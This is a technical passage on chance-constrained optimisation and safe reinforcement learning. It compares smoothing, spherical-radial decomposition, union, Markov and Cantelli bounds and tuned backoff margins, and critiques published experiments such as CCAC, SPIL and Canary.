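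With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0.45, the two approximations bracket the true solution of the one-step example, θ = 0.355:

| τ | Best θ, inner approximation | Best θ, outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.03 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.347 | 0.372 |

A large gap between the two means that τ is still too big, so Mohagheghi and colleagues use the outer problem to tune τ. *Chance Constrained Optimization of Elliptic PDE Systems with a Smoothing Convex Approximation* (Geletu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to systems governed by partial differential equations, with a separate constraint at each point in space. According to the paper, a joint constraint over infinitely many points is not a trivial extension.

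The safety guarantee applies to the exact mean of Θ, but a program can only estimate that mean from samples. Mohagheghi and colleagues tested the method on a small power network with uncertain wind, where each line had to stay within its limit with 98% probability. They used 20,000 samples and checked the solutions with a separate sampling method. In all three test cases, the least reliable line met its limit only 97.8% to 97.9% of the time. The shortfall is only one or two standard errors, but an optimiser tends to pick decisions that look safer on its own sample than they are. A designer who needs the full 98% should set a slightly higher target.

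Bernhard and colleagues smooth the indicator with an outer approximation. It assigns 1 to every safe outcome and a positive value to unsafe ones, so it overestimates the probability of safety. They compensate by requiring a higher probability than the original constraint does.

### Two algorithms for neural policies: CCAC and SPIL

Two related algorithms from 2021 backpropagate through a model to train a deterministic neural policy under a joint chance constraint. Both estimate the violation probability by counting unsafe simulated runs and smooth the indicator only to compute the gradient, so smoothing does not bias their check of whether the constraint holds.

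*Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, by Peng, Mu and colleagues, presents chance constrained actor-critic (CCAC). CCAC uses the gradient of the expected number of unsafe steps instead of ∇p(θ), and replaces each step's indicator with a sigmoid of width 0.1. While the violation probability, estimated by counting, exceeds δ, CCAC adds a penalty that pushes the expected number of unsafe steps down. Once the constraint holds, it follows the reward gradient alone.

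Reducing the number of unsafe steps usually reduces the violation probability. But if a change to the policy shortens each violation from five steps to one and makes violations three times as common, the expected number of unsafe steps falls by 40% while the violation probability triples. CCAC would then update the policy in the wrong direction. The rise in violations would show up in its count of unsafe runs, but that count would not correct the gradient.

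In the test, a simulated car had to stay at least two metres behind another car for 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a tolerance of 10%, CCAC was safe on 90.3% of runs and had a return of 50.2. A model-free method was safe on 99.7% of runs and had a return of 31.8. However, the model-free method had to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is a stricter constraint, so its lower return is weak evidence about the quality of its gradient.

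The learning speeds are better evidence. CCAC converged within 1,000 iterations, compared with about 5,000 for the model-free method. A third method, which used a fixed penalty but also backpropagated through the model, converged as quickly as CCAC. This suggests the speed came from the model's derivatives, not from how CCAC handles the constraint.

The second algorithm, SPIL, takes its name from its rule for adjusting the multiplier. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, use the function Θ from the previous section to smooth the indicator that a whole run is safe. The smoothed value of a run is

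∏ₜ Θ(τ, −gₜ),

where gₜ is the margin at step t. Unlike the gradient in CCAC, the gradient of this product's mean approaches the true gradient of the safety probability as τ approaches zero, by a theorem that the paper cites from earlier work. SPIL uses a small fixed τ.

Each factor in the product can exceed 1, and the excess compounds over time. For a physical robot, Peng and colleagues chose τ = 0.07, m₁ = 1 and a horizon of 25 steps, so a safe run can have a smoothed value of up to 1.07²⁵, or about 5.4. Estimating the safety probability by counting safe runs avoids this error, but the gradient is still inflated. A smaller multiplier can offset much of this inflation.

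The SPIL simulations used τ = 0.001, which makes the product almost exact but the kernel extremely narrow. The task again required a gap of at least two metres, and with this kernel a run contributes noticeably to the gradient only if its gap comes within about a centimetre of that limit. SPIL simulated 4,096 runs per update, which may have provided enough such cases. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies three settings of the multiplier rule but not τ, so it doesn't show how much the choice of τ matters.

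With a required safety of 99.9%, SPIL reached the target in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that computed the safety gradient with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. The paper counts an iteration as 4,096 state-action pairs for both versions, but it also describes SPIL as simulating 4,096 trajectories of 40 steps each. If each pair started a trajectory, SPIL used many more simulated steps per iteration than the PPO version.

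Both car-following models were linear and free of collisions, which makes backpropagation easy. Each policy also ran in the model it was trained in, so the results do not measure the effect of model error.

### Errors in the model and at contacts

Backpropagation through a model gives the derivative of the model's violation probability, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the noise in a model of the one-step example has a standard deviation of 0.8, while the real noise has a standard deviation of 1. At θ = 0 the model's derivative is 0.022 instead of 0.054. Under the model, θ can also rise to 0.684 before the violation probability exceeds the 5% limit, but at that value 9.4% of real draws are unsafe. Simulating more runs does not reduce this error. The likelihood-ratio estimator avoids it if the runs come from the real system, but not if they come from the faulty model.

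The SPIL paper describes its model of the physical robot as "relatively naive and inaccurate", with noise levels set from experience. The trained robot still avoided a moving obstacle in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle was deliberately moved into its path. This shows that the policy transferred to the real robot, but five scenarios are far too few to test the required safety of 99%. A policy that is safe only 90% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing five independent trials.

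Contacts cause a different problem, because a small change in the action can make a trajectory jump. For example, a ball rolls θ + ξ metres towards a kerb one metre away. If it reaches the kerb, it drops onto the road and rolls another 1.5 metres. Ending up more than two metres from the start is unsafe, so every ball that reaches the kerb is unsafe. At θ = 0 the true derivative of the violation probability is φ(1) = 0.242.

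The derivative of the ball's final position is 1 on either side of the kerb, and backpropagation misses the jump at the kerb itself. No ball stops between 1 and 2.5 metres, so none is close to the safety limit. With h = 0.1 the smoothed gradient is less than 10⁻⁶, even though the program has smoothed the violation indicator correctly, because the jump that matters is in the dynamics.

Some simulators soften contacts, for example by modelling a hard surface as a stiff spring. If this makes the ball's final position rise steeply but continuously over one centimetre at the kerb, the smoothed gradient is about right on average. But only about one draw in 1,600 contributes noticeably, and its relative variance is about 1,800. The likelihood-ratio estimator, which does not differentiate the dynamics, has a relative variance of 5.8.

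Derivatives can also grow over a long run. If each step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 1.1, the effect is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and a few runs can dominate the average gradient. Stopping backpropagation after a fixed number of steps limits this growth, but the gradient then omits the later effects of each action.

### A closed form for linear systems with Gaussian noise

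If the dynamics and the policy are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, every state is Gaussian too, and an individual constraint needs neither sampling nor smoothing. Suppose that some linear function of the state at time t must not exceed d, and that it has mean μ(θ) and standard deviation σ(θ). With z = (d − μ)/σ, the violation probability and its gradient are

p = 1 − Φ(z) and ∇p = φ(z)(∇μ + z∇σ)/σ.

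The constraint p ≤ 0.05 is equivalent to μ + 1.645σ ≤ d. The policy can satisfy it by lowering the average or by reducing the variability.

For example, suppose a gust moves a drone by ξ₁, the policy then moves it by m − kξ₁, and a second gust moves it by ξ₂. Both gusts are independent standard normal variables, and the final position must not exceed 2 with probability at least 95%. If the policy ignores the first gust (k = 0), the standard deviation of the final position is 1.41, and m can be at most −0.33. If it fully corrects for the first gust (k = 1), the standard deviation falls to 1 and m can rise to 0.355.

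Dey (2025), in *On Solving Chance Constrained Models with Gaussian Mixture Distribition*, notes that with normal noise, a linear chance constraint becomes a second-order cone constraint, a convex form that standard solvers handle well. If the noise is a mixture of several normal distributions, as when the wind is usually light but sometimes stormy, the constraint loses this convex form, so Dey approximates Φ with straight-line segments and solves a mixed-integer problem. The gradient is still easy to compute, because the violation probability is the weighted average of the formula above over the mixture's components.

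A joint constraint generally has no such formula even in a linear system, because the states at different steps are correlated.

### Integrating along rays

For joint constraints with Gaussian noise, the spherical-radial decomposition removes the step in the indicator without smoothing it. It splits a vector of K independent standard normal draws into a direction v and a length R. The direction is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and the length is independent of the direction and follows the chi distribution with K degrees of freedom.

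Now fix a direction and increase the length from zero, as if turning up the strength of a particular sequence of gusts. If the run is safe without noise, it stays safe until the length reaches some radius ρ(θ, v), where the run touches the limit. The probability that the random length is below this radius is F(ρ), where F is the distribution function of the chi distribution. Averaging over directions gives

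P(safe) = E[F(ρ(θ, v))].

If the noise is correlated, the ray follows Lv instead of v, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ equal to the covariance. A ray that never reaches the limit has an infinite radius and contributes a probability of 1.

The program can differentiate this average direction by direction, because F(ρ) changes smoothly as the boundary moves. The radius rarely has a formula, but it satisfies g(θ, ρLv) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

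∇_θ ρ = −∇_θ g / ⟨∇_w g, Lv⟩,

where ∇_w g is the gradient with respect to the noise and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The denominator is the rate at which the margin shrinks along the ray. Each direction therefore contributes f(ρ)∇_θ ρ to the gradient of the safety probability, where f is the density of the chi distribution.

### Four rays in a two-step problem

Suppose we add a second step with independent noise to the one-step example, and both θ + ξ₁ and θ + ξ₂ must be at most 2. At θ = 0, the safety probability is Φ(2)² = 0.955, and its derivative is −2φ(2)Φ(2) = −0.1055.

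With two draws, the chi distribution has F(r) = 1 − exp(−r²/2) and f(r) = r exp(−r²/2). In the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), the two outcomes at length r are θ + 0.8r and θ + 0.6r, so the first reaches the limit of 2 sooner, at ρ = (2 − θ)/0.8. At θ = 0, ρ is 2.5, and a run in this direction is safe with probability F(2.5) = 0.956. Increasing θ shortens ρ at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so this direction contributes −1.25 × f(2.5) = −0.137 to the derivative.

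| Direction v | Radius ρ | Probability of safety | Contribution to the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.865 | −0.271 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.5 | 0.956 | −0.137 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 3.33 | 0.996 | −0.021 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | infinite | 1 | 0 |

These four directions average 0.954 and −0.107, very close to the true values. Four randomly chosen directions would not usually be this accurate, but the method is still efficient. Its relative variance is 1.08 per direction, compared with 25.5 per run for the unsafe-weighted likelihood-ratio estimator, so a standard error of 10% requires about 110 directions instead of 2,550 runs. The original one-step example has only two directions, +1 and −1, and using both gives the exact derivative.

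### Conditions and extensions

The simplest version of the method assumes that each ray crosses the limit at most once. This holds if the margin g is convex in the noise and negative at the noise's mean. The condition on the mean is rarely a problem in practice because, as Hantoute and colleagues note, if it fails, the probability of safety is at most 50%.

The decomposition also works for other noise distributions. For noise with a general continuous density, van Ackooij and colleagues replace the chi density with one computed from the noise density along each ray. Contador and colleagues extend the method to Gaussian mixtures. For each ray, the program picks a component at random according to its weight, starts the ray at that component's mean and uses its covariance. They prove that the resulting estimates of the probability and its gradient converge to the true values, with a sampling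 error proportional to 1/√N for N rays.

The method becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Wang and Stadler (2026), in *Infinite-dimensional spherical-radial decomposition for probabilistic functions, with application to constrained optimal control*, study the case where only a fixed number of noise dimensions affect the outcome but the program draws rays in K dimensions. They prove that the method then reduces the variance of the probability estimate, compared with ordinary sampling, by at most a constant divided by √K. A vector of many normal draws has an almost constant length, so fixing its direction leaves little randomness to average over. For a drone flight with 300 random numbers, the length is about 17.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. On most rays, F(ρ) may therefore be close to 0 or 1, much like the original indicator.

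Random fields, such as a force that varies continuously across a surface, have infinitely many dimensions. Earlier methods kept only the first K terms of a series for the field, which introduced bias. Wang and Stadler use rays for the first K terms and ordinary sampling for the rest. The sampled part can move the starting point of a ray outside the safe set, so the ray may enter the set at one radius and leave at another. The probability of safety on that ray is F(ρ_out) − F(ρ_in), or zero if the ray misses the set. This estimator has no truncation bias. Wang and Stadler derive its gradient for constraints that are linear in the noise, and apply it to a control problem governed by a partial differential equation, with a joint constraint on the state across the whole domain.

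### Why neural policies are a poor fit for rays

A neural policy reacts to the noise, so the margin is generally not convex. For example, a drone may keep flying safely in a weak gust, hit a wall in a moderate one and land early in a strong one. The ray is then safe, unsafe and safe again, so a program that stops at the first crossing underestimates the probability of safety. The program could search for every crossing and add up the safe intervals, but a coarse search can miss some crossings.

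The search also requires a lot of computation, because checking one point on a ray means simulating an entire trajectory. Repeated halving takes about ten simulations to narrow a single crossing to a thousandth of the initial interval, so searching 1,000 directions takes about 10,000 simulations per update.

If the dynamics are unknown, the program usually cannot follow a ray. For example, a real drone cannot repeat a flight with every gust exactly 10% stronger. A black-box simulator that accepts the noise as an input can repeat a run with the noise scaled this way, but it does not supply the derivatives of g, and finite differences are impractical for a large network.

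## Replacing the chance constraint by a stricter one that is easier to differentiate

Smoothing and rays need a model that the program can differentiate, and the likelihood-ratio estimator needs enough violations among the samples. If neither is available, the designer can constrain a different quantity whose gradient is easier to estimate.

If this quantity, u(θ), is never smaller than the violation probability p(θ), then u(θ) ≤ δ implies the chance constraint, so the substitute is conservative, as with a one-sided smoothing. However, the best policy that satisfies the substitute may achieve a lower reward than the chance constraint would allow, and in some problems no policy satisfies the substitute.

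The gap between u and p also leaves some room for estimation error. A policy that passes only because the program's estimate of u is slightly too low may still satisfy the chance constraint.

### The union bound

For a joint constraint, let n(τ) be the number of unsafe states in a trajectory. On a safe run, n(τ) and the violation indicator I(τ) are both zero. On an unsafe run, I(τ) is 1 and n(τ) is at least 1. So I(τ) ≤ n(τ) on every run, and averaging both sides gives the union bound:

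p(θ) ≤ E[n(τ)] = Σₜ P(sₜ is unsafe).

If the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, the chance constraint holds.

This substitute is convenient because n(τ) is a sum of per-step terms. Any algorithm for constraints on expected cost can handle it with an ordinary critic and without tracking earlier violations. But safe runs still have a cost of zero, so the substitute does not solve the problem of rare violations.

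The union bound overstates the violation probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe states in an unsafe run. If the episode ends at the first violation, that number is 1 and the bound is exact. If a drone that strays into a forbidden zone takes ten steps to leave it, the bound is ten times too high, and a tolerance of 5% effectively becomes 0.5%.

A common way to apply the bound is to divide the tolerance equally among the steps. With T = 20 steps after a safe start and δ = 0.05, each step may be unsafe with probability 0.0025. How strict this is depends on how violations at different steps are related:

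| Relation between violations | Joint violation probability at 0.0025 per step | Per-step probability that would use the full 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At most one per run | 0.0500 | 0.0025 |
| Independent | 0.0488 | 0.00256 |
| All on the same runs | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The equal split is nearly exact when violations at different steps are independent, but 20 times too strict when the same runs are unsafe at every step. Neighbouring states in a trajectory are usually similar, so many control problems fall between these two cases.

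The equal split is also stricter than the union bound requires. If a drone is at risk only in the last two steps of its landing, with a violation probability of 0.02 at each, the sum is 0.04 and the chance constraint holds, but the equal split would reject the policy. Chen and colleagues avoid this by limiting the sum.

### How much reward the union bound can cost

Let J* be the best reward under the chance constraint and Ĵ the best reward when E[n(τ)] must be at most δ. Let ν be the optimal multiplier in the second problem, which is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit on the expected number of unsafe states is relaxed. Chen and colleagues prove that

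Ĵ ≤ J* ≤ Ĵ + νδT.

(They express the constraint as a share of time, so their multiplier is T + 1 times larger and their bound looks slightly different.)

The first inequality holds because every policy that passes the substitute also satisfies the chance constraint. The second takes three steps:

1. A trajectory has T + 1 states, so an unsafe run contains at most T + 1 unsafe ones. A policy with p(θ) ≤ δ therefore has E[n(τ)] ≤ (T + 1)δ.
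2. The best policy under the chance constraint thus satisfies the looser limit (T + 1)δ, so J* is at most the best reward under that limit.
3. Going from δ to (T + 1)δ relaxes the limit by Tδ, and each unit raises the best reward by at most ν.

The last step requires diminishing returns from relaxing the limit. Chen and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the parameters θ can represent every possible policy. They note that a sufficiently rich class, such as deep neural networks, approximately satisfies this assumption, with an error that shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

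With T = 20 and δ = 0.05, Tδ equals 1, so the loss is at most ν. This is a weak guarantee, because ν is the penalty for one additional unsafe state per run, while the constraint allows only one in every 20 runs. For a fixed multiplier, the bound shrinks as δ approaches zero, but Chen and colleagues point out that the multiplier also depends on δ. A tighter constraint is often harder to satisfy, which makes the multiplier larger.

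### Limiting the average cost with Markov's inequality

A similar argument works for a limit on total cost if costs cannot be negative. Every unsafe run costs more than ℓ and every safe run costs at least zero, so ℓI(τ) ≤ C(τ). Averaging both sides gives Markov's inequality:

p(θ) ≤ E[C(τ)]/ℓ.

An expected cost of at most δℓ therefore guarantees the chance constraint. (The union bound is the same inequality applied to the number of unsafe states, with a threshold of 1.)

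The designer can now use any algorithm for expected costs, but with a much lower limit. For ℓ = 25 and δ = 0.05, the mean cost must not exceed 1.25. A robot that uses exactly two units of battery on every run fails this test, even though it never comes close to 25. The inequality is nearly exact only if almost every run has a cost of either zero or just over ℓ. It therefore works better for costs that most runs avoid, such as overloads, than for costs that every run incurs.

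Lu and Yi measured the loss on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid, with a simulated battery at one of its nodes. At each step the policy charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. The cost is the severity of overloads on the transmission lines, and its discounted total may exceed 0.3 with probability at most 0.15. Markov's inequality replaces this with a limit of 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 on the expected cost. Using the true model of the grid, Lu and Yi found the best return under each constraint:

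| Constraint | Best return |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint, deterministic policy | 4.46376 |
| Expected cost at most 0.045, policy drawn at random before each run | 4.45525 |
| Expected cost at most 0.045, deterministic policy | 4.45213 |

The first two returns differ by 0.00851, or about 0.2%. This is small, but a percentage of the total return can understate the loss if every policy earns most of that return.

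The stricter constraint had a larger effect on learning. Lu and Yi also ran versions of both methods that estimated the grid's behaviour from samples and allowed for estimation error. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy in any test with up to 10,000 samples, and even with a million its average return was only 4.45489. This is probably because a limit of 0.045 leaves little room for a safety margin on the estimated cost.

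### Using the mean and the variance

Markov's inequality ignores how much the cost varies between runs. Cantelli's inequality uses this information. If the total cost has mean μ and variance σ², then for any k > 0,

P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

To prove it, take any v ≥ 0. Whenever C is at least μ + k, the square (C − μ + v)² is at least (k + v)². The mean of this square is σ² + v², so by Markov's inequality the probability that C ≥ μ + k is at most (σ² + v²)/(k + v)². Choosing v = σ²/k minimises this bound, which becomes σ²/(σ² + k²). Tangri and Calliess cite a proof that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter for all distributions.

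Now set k = ℓ − μ and require the bound to be at most δ. Rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

B(θ) = (1/δ − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0, with μ ≤ ℓ.

The condition on the mean is needed because squaring ℓ − μ removes its sign. Without this condition, a policy whose mean cost is far above the limit could pass.

The stricter constraint requires the mean cost to be at least √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations below the limit. For δ = 0.05 this is 4.36 standard deviations, whereas 1.645 would be enough if the cost were normally distributed. In the one-step example σ is 1, so θ can be at most 2 − 4.36 = −2.36, compared with the exact answer of 0.355. At θ = −2.36, about one draw in 150,000 is unsafe, although the chance constraint permits one in 20.

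Part of this strictness comes from variation in the harmless direction. An action of −5 is perfectly safe, but it adds to the variance. If the cost is max(x, 0) instead of x, exactly the same draws exceed the limit, and the Cantelli constraint permits much larger values of θ. Markov's inequality also becomes applicable, because the cost is no longer negative:

| Constraint | Largest permitted θ | Violation probability at that θ |
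|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0.355 | 5% |
| Cantelli, with cost max(x, 0) | −0.50 | 0.6% |
| Markov, with cost max(x, 0) | −0.90 | 0.2% |
| Cantelli, with cost x | −2.36 | 0.0007% |

The cost's definition can therefore matter more than the choice of inequality.

### Turning the second moment into a sum over steps

The variance is E[C²] − μ², and the squared total cost is not a sum of per-step costs. Tangri and Calliess rewrite it as one by keeping track of the cost so far. Let yₜ be the cost incurred before step t. A further cost cₜ raises the square of the running total by

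(yₜ + cₜ)² − yₜ² = cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ.

The running total starts at zero and ends at C, so these increases add up to C². For example, costs of 3, 1 and 2 give increases of 9, 7 and 20, which add up to 36, the square of 6. (With discounted costs, each term also includes powers of the discount factor.)

The quantity cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ is the augmented cost. It depends on the past through yₜ, so yₜ has to be part of the state, much like the remaining budget. A standard algorithm can then learn a critic for the augmented cost and estimate the gradient of E[C²]. The gradient of the constraint is

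∇B = (1/δ − 1)∇E[C²] + 2(ℓ − μ/δ)∇μ.

Both gradients on the right are gradients of expected sums. The coefficient of ∇μ contains the unknown mean μ, which the program replaces with the batch average. This introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a batch of N runs.

### How the variance depends on the tolerance

Only unsafe runs contribute to the unsafe-weighted estimate of ∇p(θ), but every run with a nonzero cost contributes to the estimate of ∇B. Tangri and Calliess compare the relative variances of these two estimates and of an estimate of the gradient of CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction δ of runs. Let f be the probability that a run has a nonzero cost.

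| Constraint on | Runs that contribute | Relative variance with N runs |
|---|---|---|
| The violation indicator | Cost above ℓ | Order 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | Worst fraction δ | Order 1/(δN) |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | Any nonzero cost | Order 1/(fN) |

Estimates of the constraint's value, which an algorithm needs to check whether the constraint holds, have relative variances of the same orders. As δ and p approach zero, the first two relative variances grow without limit, while the third stays bounded as long as f does not also approach zero.

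The result covers non-negative costs and estimates made without a critic. It also rests on four assumptions:

- The limit ℓ and the cost level exceeded with probability δ are both positive, and no single cost value has positive probability at that level.
- Among the runs that contribute to an estimate, the mean square of the contributions is at most a fixed multiple of their squared mean, however small p, δ and f are.
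- The two terms of the Cantelli constraint do not nearly cancel, and neither do the two terms of its gradient.
- The constraint's value is not too close to zero compared with the part estimated from samples. (A relative error is meaningless for a quantity that is almost zero.)

Tangri and Calliess extend the result to signed costs, for which f is the probability of a nonzero cost. It is then 1 in the one-step example with cost x. The order of growth leaves out constant factors, however, and these can be large. With δ = 0.05 and the exact mean in the coefficient, the relative variances per draw are:

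| θ | Violation probability | Unsafe-weighted estimate of ∇p | Estimate of ∇B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0228 | 44 | 340 |
| −2.36 | 0.0000065 | 153,000 | 94 |

At θ = 0, the Cantelli gradient needs almost eight times as many draws as the likelihood-ratio estimate. The second moment is at its minimum at this point, so the true derivative of the second moment is zero and estimating it only adds noise. The second assumption excludes this case. At θ = −2.36, where violations almost never occur, the Cantelli gradient needs about 1/1,600 as many draws as the likelihood-ratio estimate.

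The advantage disappears if few runs incur any cost. For a joint constraint with a cost of 1 in each unsafe state and a limit of zero, only unsafe runs have a cost, so f equals p. The method is therefore useful for constraints on battery use or wear, but not for collisions that add no cost before they happen.

### The experiments with Canary

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, adds the Cantelli constraint and the limit on the mean to the CPO update, which restricts how far the policy can move at each step. If no permitted step can bring the estimated mean cost below ℓ, Canary reduces the mean as far as it can. If a permitted step can keep the mean below ℓ but none can satisfy the Cantelli constraint, it reduces B instead.

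They tested it on three tasks with a tolerance of 2%:

- In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forwards, and the cost is its battery use, with a limit of 150.
- In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target and avoid hazardous areas, with a limit of 100.
- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid, where each visit to an icy tile costs 1, with a limit of 5.5.

Of the four other algorithms, PPO ignores the constraint and CPO uses the violation indicator as its cost. CPPO and CVaR-CPO both limit CVaR, CPPO with a multiplier and CVaR-CPO with a CPO-style update. Each method had 30 training runs per task, and all figures below are averages over the second half of training. The reliability column gives the share of training runs whose average violation probability was at most 2%.

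| Task and method | Violation probability | Reliability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt, PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt, CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt, CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt, CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal, Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal, PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal, CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal, CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
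| PointGoal, CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake, PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake, CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake, CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake, CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest average violation probability on every task. Its violation probability also fluctuated least during the second half of training, although on IcyLake its lead over CVaR-CPO was slight. On EcoAnt it was the only method that met the constraint with any regularity.

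On PointGoal, however, CVaR-CPO was as reliable as Canary. Its average reward was also higher (6.4 against 4.0), but the standard errors were 2.0 and 0.6, so the difference could be due to chance. Tangri and Calliess describe Canary as the only method that reliably satisfies the constraint in every environment. This is true if 87% counts as reliable, but Canary's advantage over CVaR-CPO comes from the other two tasks.

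The IcyLake result is also less reassuring than it looks. Canary's violation probability was at or below 2% in 26 of 30 training runs (87%), but its standard error was 0.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of almost 4 points across runs. At least one of the other four runs must therefore have averaged about 10% or more. CVaR-CPO failed more often, but its runs varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1 point around 2%.

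On EcoAnt, Canary used only a tenth of the permitted 2% violation probability and scored 81, while CPO exceeded the tolerance by one percentage point and scored 203. A policy with a violation probability just under 2% might score much higher than 81. One could test this by tightening CPO's tolerance or loosening Canary's until both violate the constraint equally often. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of Canary's reliability comes from a less noisy gradient and how much from aiming for a stricter target.

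In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 training runs per setting, Canary's violation probability settled at between a quarter and a half of each tolerance. A designer could therefore set a looser tolerance and measure the resulting violation probability, but would lose the guarantee.

That guarantee did not apply on EcoAnt and PointGoal, because every training run on these tasks broke the Cantelli constraint on average. At δ = 0.02, the constraint requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, but the median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most of these runs satisfied the chance constraint only because Cantelli's inequality is so loose. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs kept the mean cost even further below the limit than the Cantelli constraint required.

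Tangri and Calliess also prove a limit on how much one update can violate the Cantelli constraint. This limit grows to infinity as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, so the limit gives no guarantee for them.

The variance measurements support the theory more directly. On IcyLake, the relative variances for the indicator and CVaR constraints rose as the tolerance became stricter, while Canary's stayed flat. Tangri and Calliess measured these variances with learned critics, which the proof does not cover.

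### Assuming a normal distribution instead

If the total cost were normally distributed, a tolerance of 2% would require its mean to be only 2.05 standard deviations below the limit, rather than seven under Cantelli's inequality. Some methods assume normality to avoid this stricter requirement.

Tangri and Calliess checked the normal approximation against the policies that Canary had learned. Given the means and standard deviations on EcoAnt, a normal distribution predicts a violation probability of about one in a billion. The actual probability was 0.2%, about two million times higher. On PointGoal, the prediction was about 30,000 times too low. A few runs had far higher costs than the rest, and the normal distribution has almost no probability so far from its mean.

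The closed form for linear systems with Gaussian noise is still valid, because the normal distribution follows from the model. For a neural policy in a complicated environment, assuming a normal distribution can make a dangerous policy look safe.

### Tightening the limit by a tuned margin

A designer can find a margin by simulation instead of deriving it from an inequality. In process control, engineers call such a margin a backoff. If the original constraint at time t is gₜ ≤ 0, the tightened one is gₜ + bₜ ≤ 0, with bₜ ≥ 0. It is hard to choose a margin that is large enough to satisfy the chance constraint but no larger than necessary.

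Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, use the following procedure for joint constraints:

1. Train a policy with all margins set to zero. The reward includes a penalty for the amount by which gₜ + bₜ exceeds zero, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can do the training.
2. Simulate this policy many times. For each constraint and each step, set the initial margin to a high quantile of gₜ minus its average.
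3. Multiply all the margins for a given constraint by a scaling factor. Retrain the policy for several values of the factors, and estimate each policy's probability of satisfying every constraint throughout a run.
4. Fit a statistical model of how far this probability is from the target as a function of the scaling factors. Use the model to choose the next factors, retrain, and repeat until the probability is close to the target.

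In the one-step example, step 2 already gives the exact answer. The 95% quantile of x is 1.645 above its average, so the average action must stay 1.645 below the limit, which gives θ = 0.355. In general, the noise in a trajectory depends on the policy, so the margins have to change after retraining.

The procedure treats the satisfaction probability as a function of one scaling factor per constraint. With so few variables, a search without derivatives is practical, so the procedure never estimates ∇p(θ). The penalty also provides a signal from safe runs that enter the margin. However, every new set of factors requires more training, although starting from the previous policy makes this faster. The search took at most 13 iterations in the paper's examples. An earlier version of the method, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval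 and colleagues, 2020), uses a single scaling factor and finds it by bisection.

Unlike the three inequalities, a tightened limit does not by itself imply the chance constraint. The evidence comes from counting safe runs. If k of S independent runs are safe, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the satisfaction probability at which k or more safe runs would occur with probability ε:

F = 1 − (the 1 − ε quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 − k and k).

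The policy passes if F is at least 1 − δ. A policy that violates the chance constraint passes this test with probability at most ε. For example, with S = 1,000, a required safety of 99% and ε = 0.01, a policy passes only if it is unsafe on at most two runs. With three unsafe runs, F is just below 99%.

This is the standard formula, as the earlier paper gives it. The later paper has ε where it should have 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the later paper's version gives a value above the observed share of safe runs whenever at least one run was unsafe, so it isn't a lower bound.

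Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. If the search tested 13 policies that all fell just short of the required safety level, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 12%. The final policy therefore needs to be tested on new runs that the search did not use.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which bacteria produce a natural food colouring. The policy controls the light and the supply of nitrate. Two constraints, on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of product to biomass, must hold throughout the batch. In the first test, the equations were known but some parameters were uncertain. In the second, they learned a model from eight simulated batches.

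| Case | Required safety | Safety without margins | Safety with margins | Product without margins | Product with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The margins reduced the amount of product by 2% in the first case and 11% in the second. These figures compare safe policies with policies that broke the constraints on most runs in one case and about half in the other. Some of the loss is therefore unavoidable if the constraints are to be obeyed, and excess caution must account for less than the full reduction. The confidence bound covers only the sampling error in simulated runs, not errors in the model, which could be the greater risk when the model is learned from eight batches.

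## Constraining a quantile or a tail average instead

The backoff procedure takes its first margins from a high quantile of the simulated costs. A designer can instead constrain that quantile directly, which is equivalent to the chance constraint, or limit the average cost of the runs above it, which is stricter.

### The same constraint in units of cost

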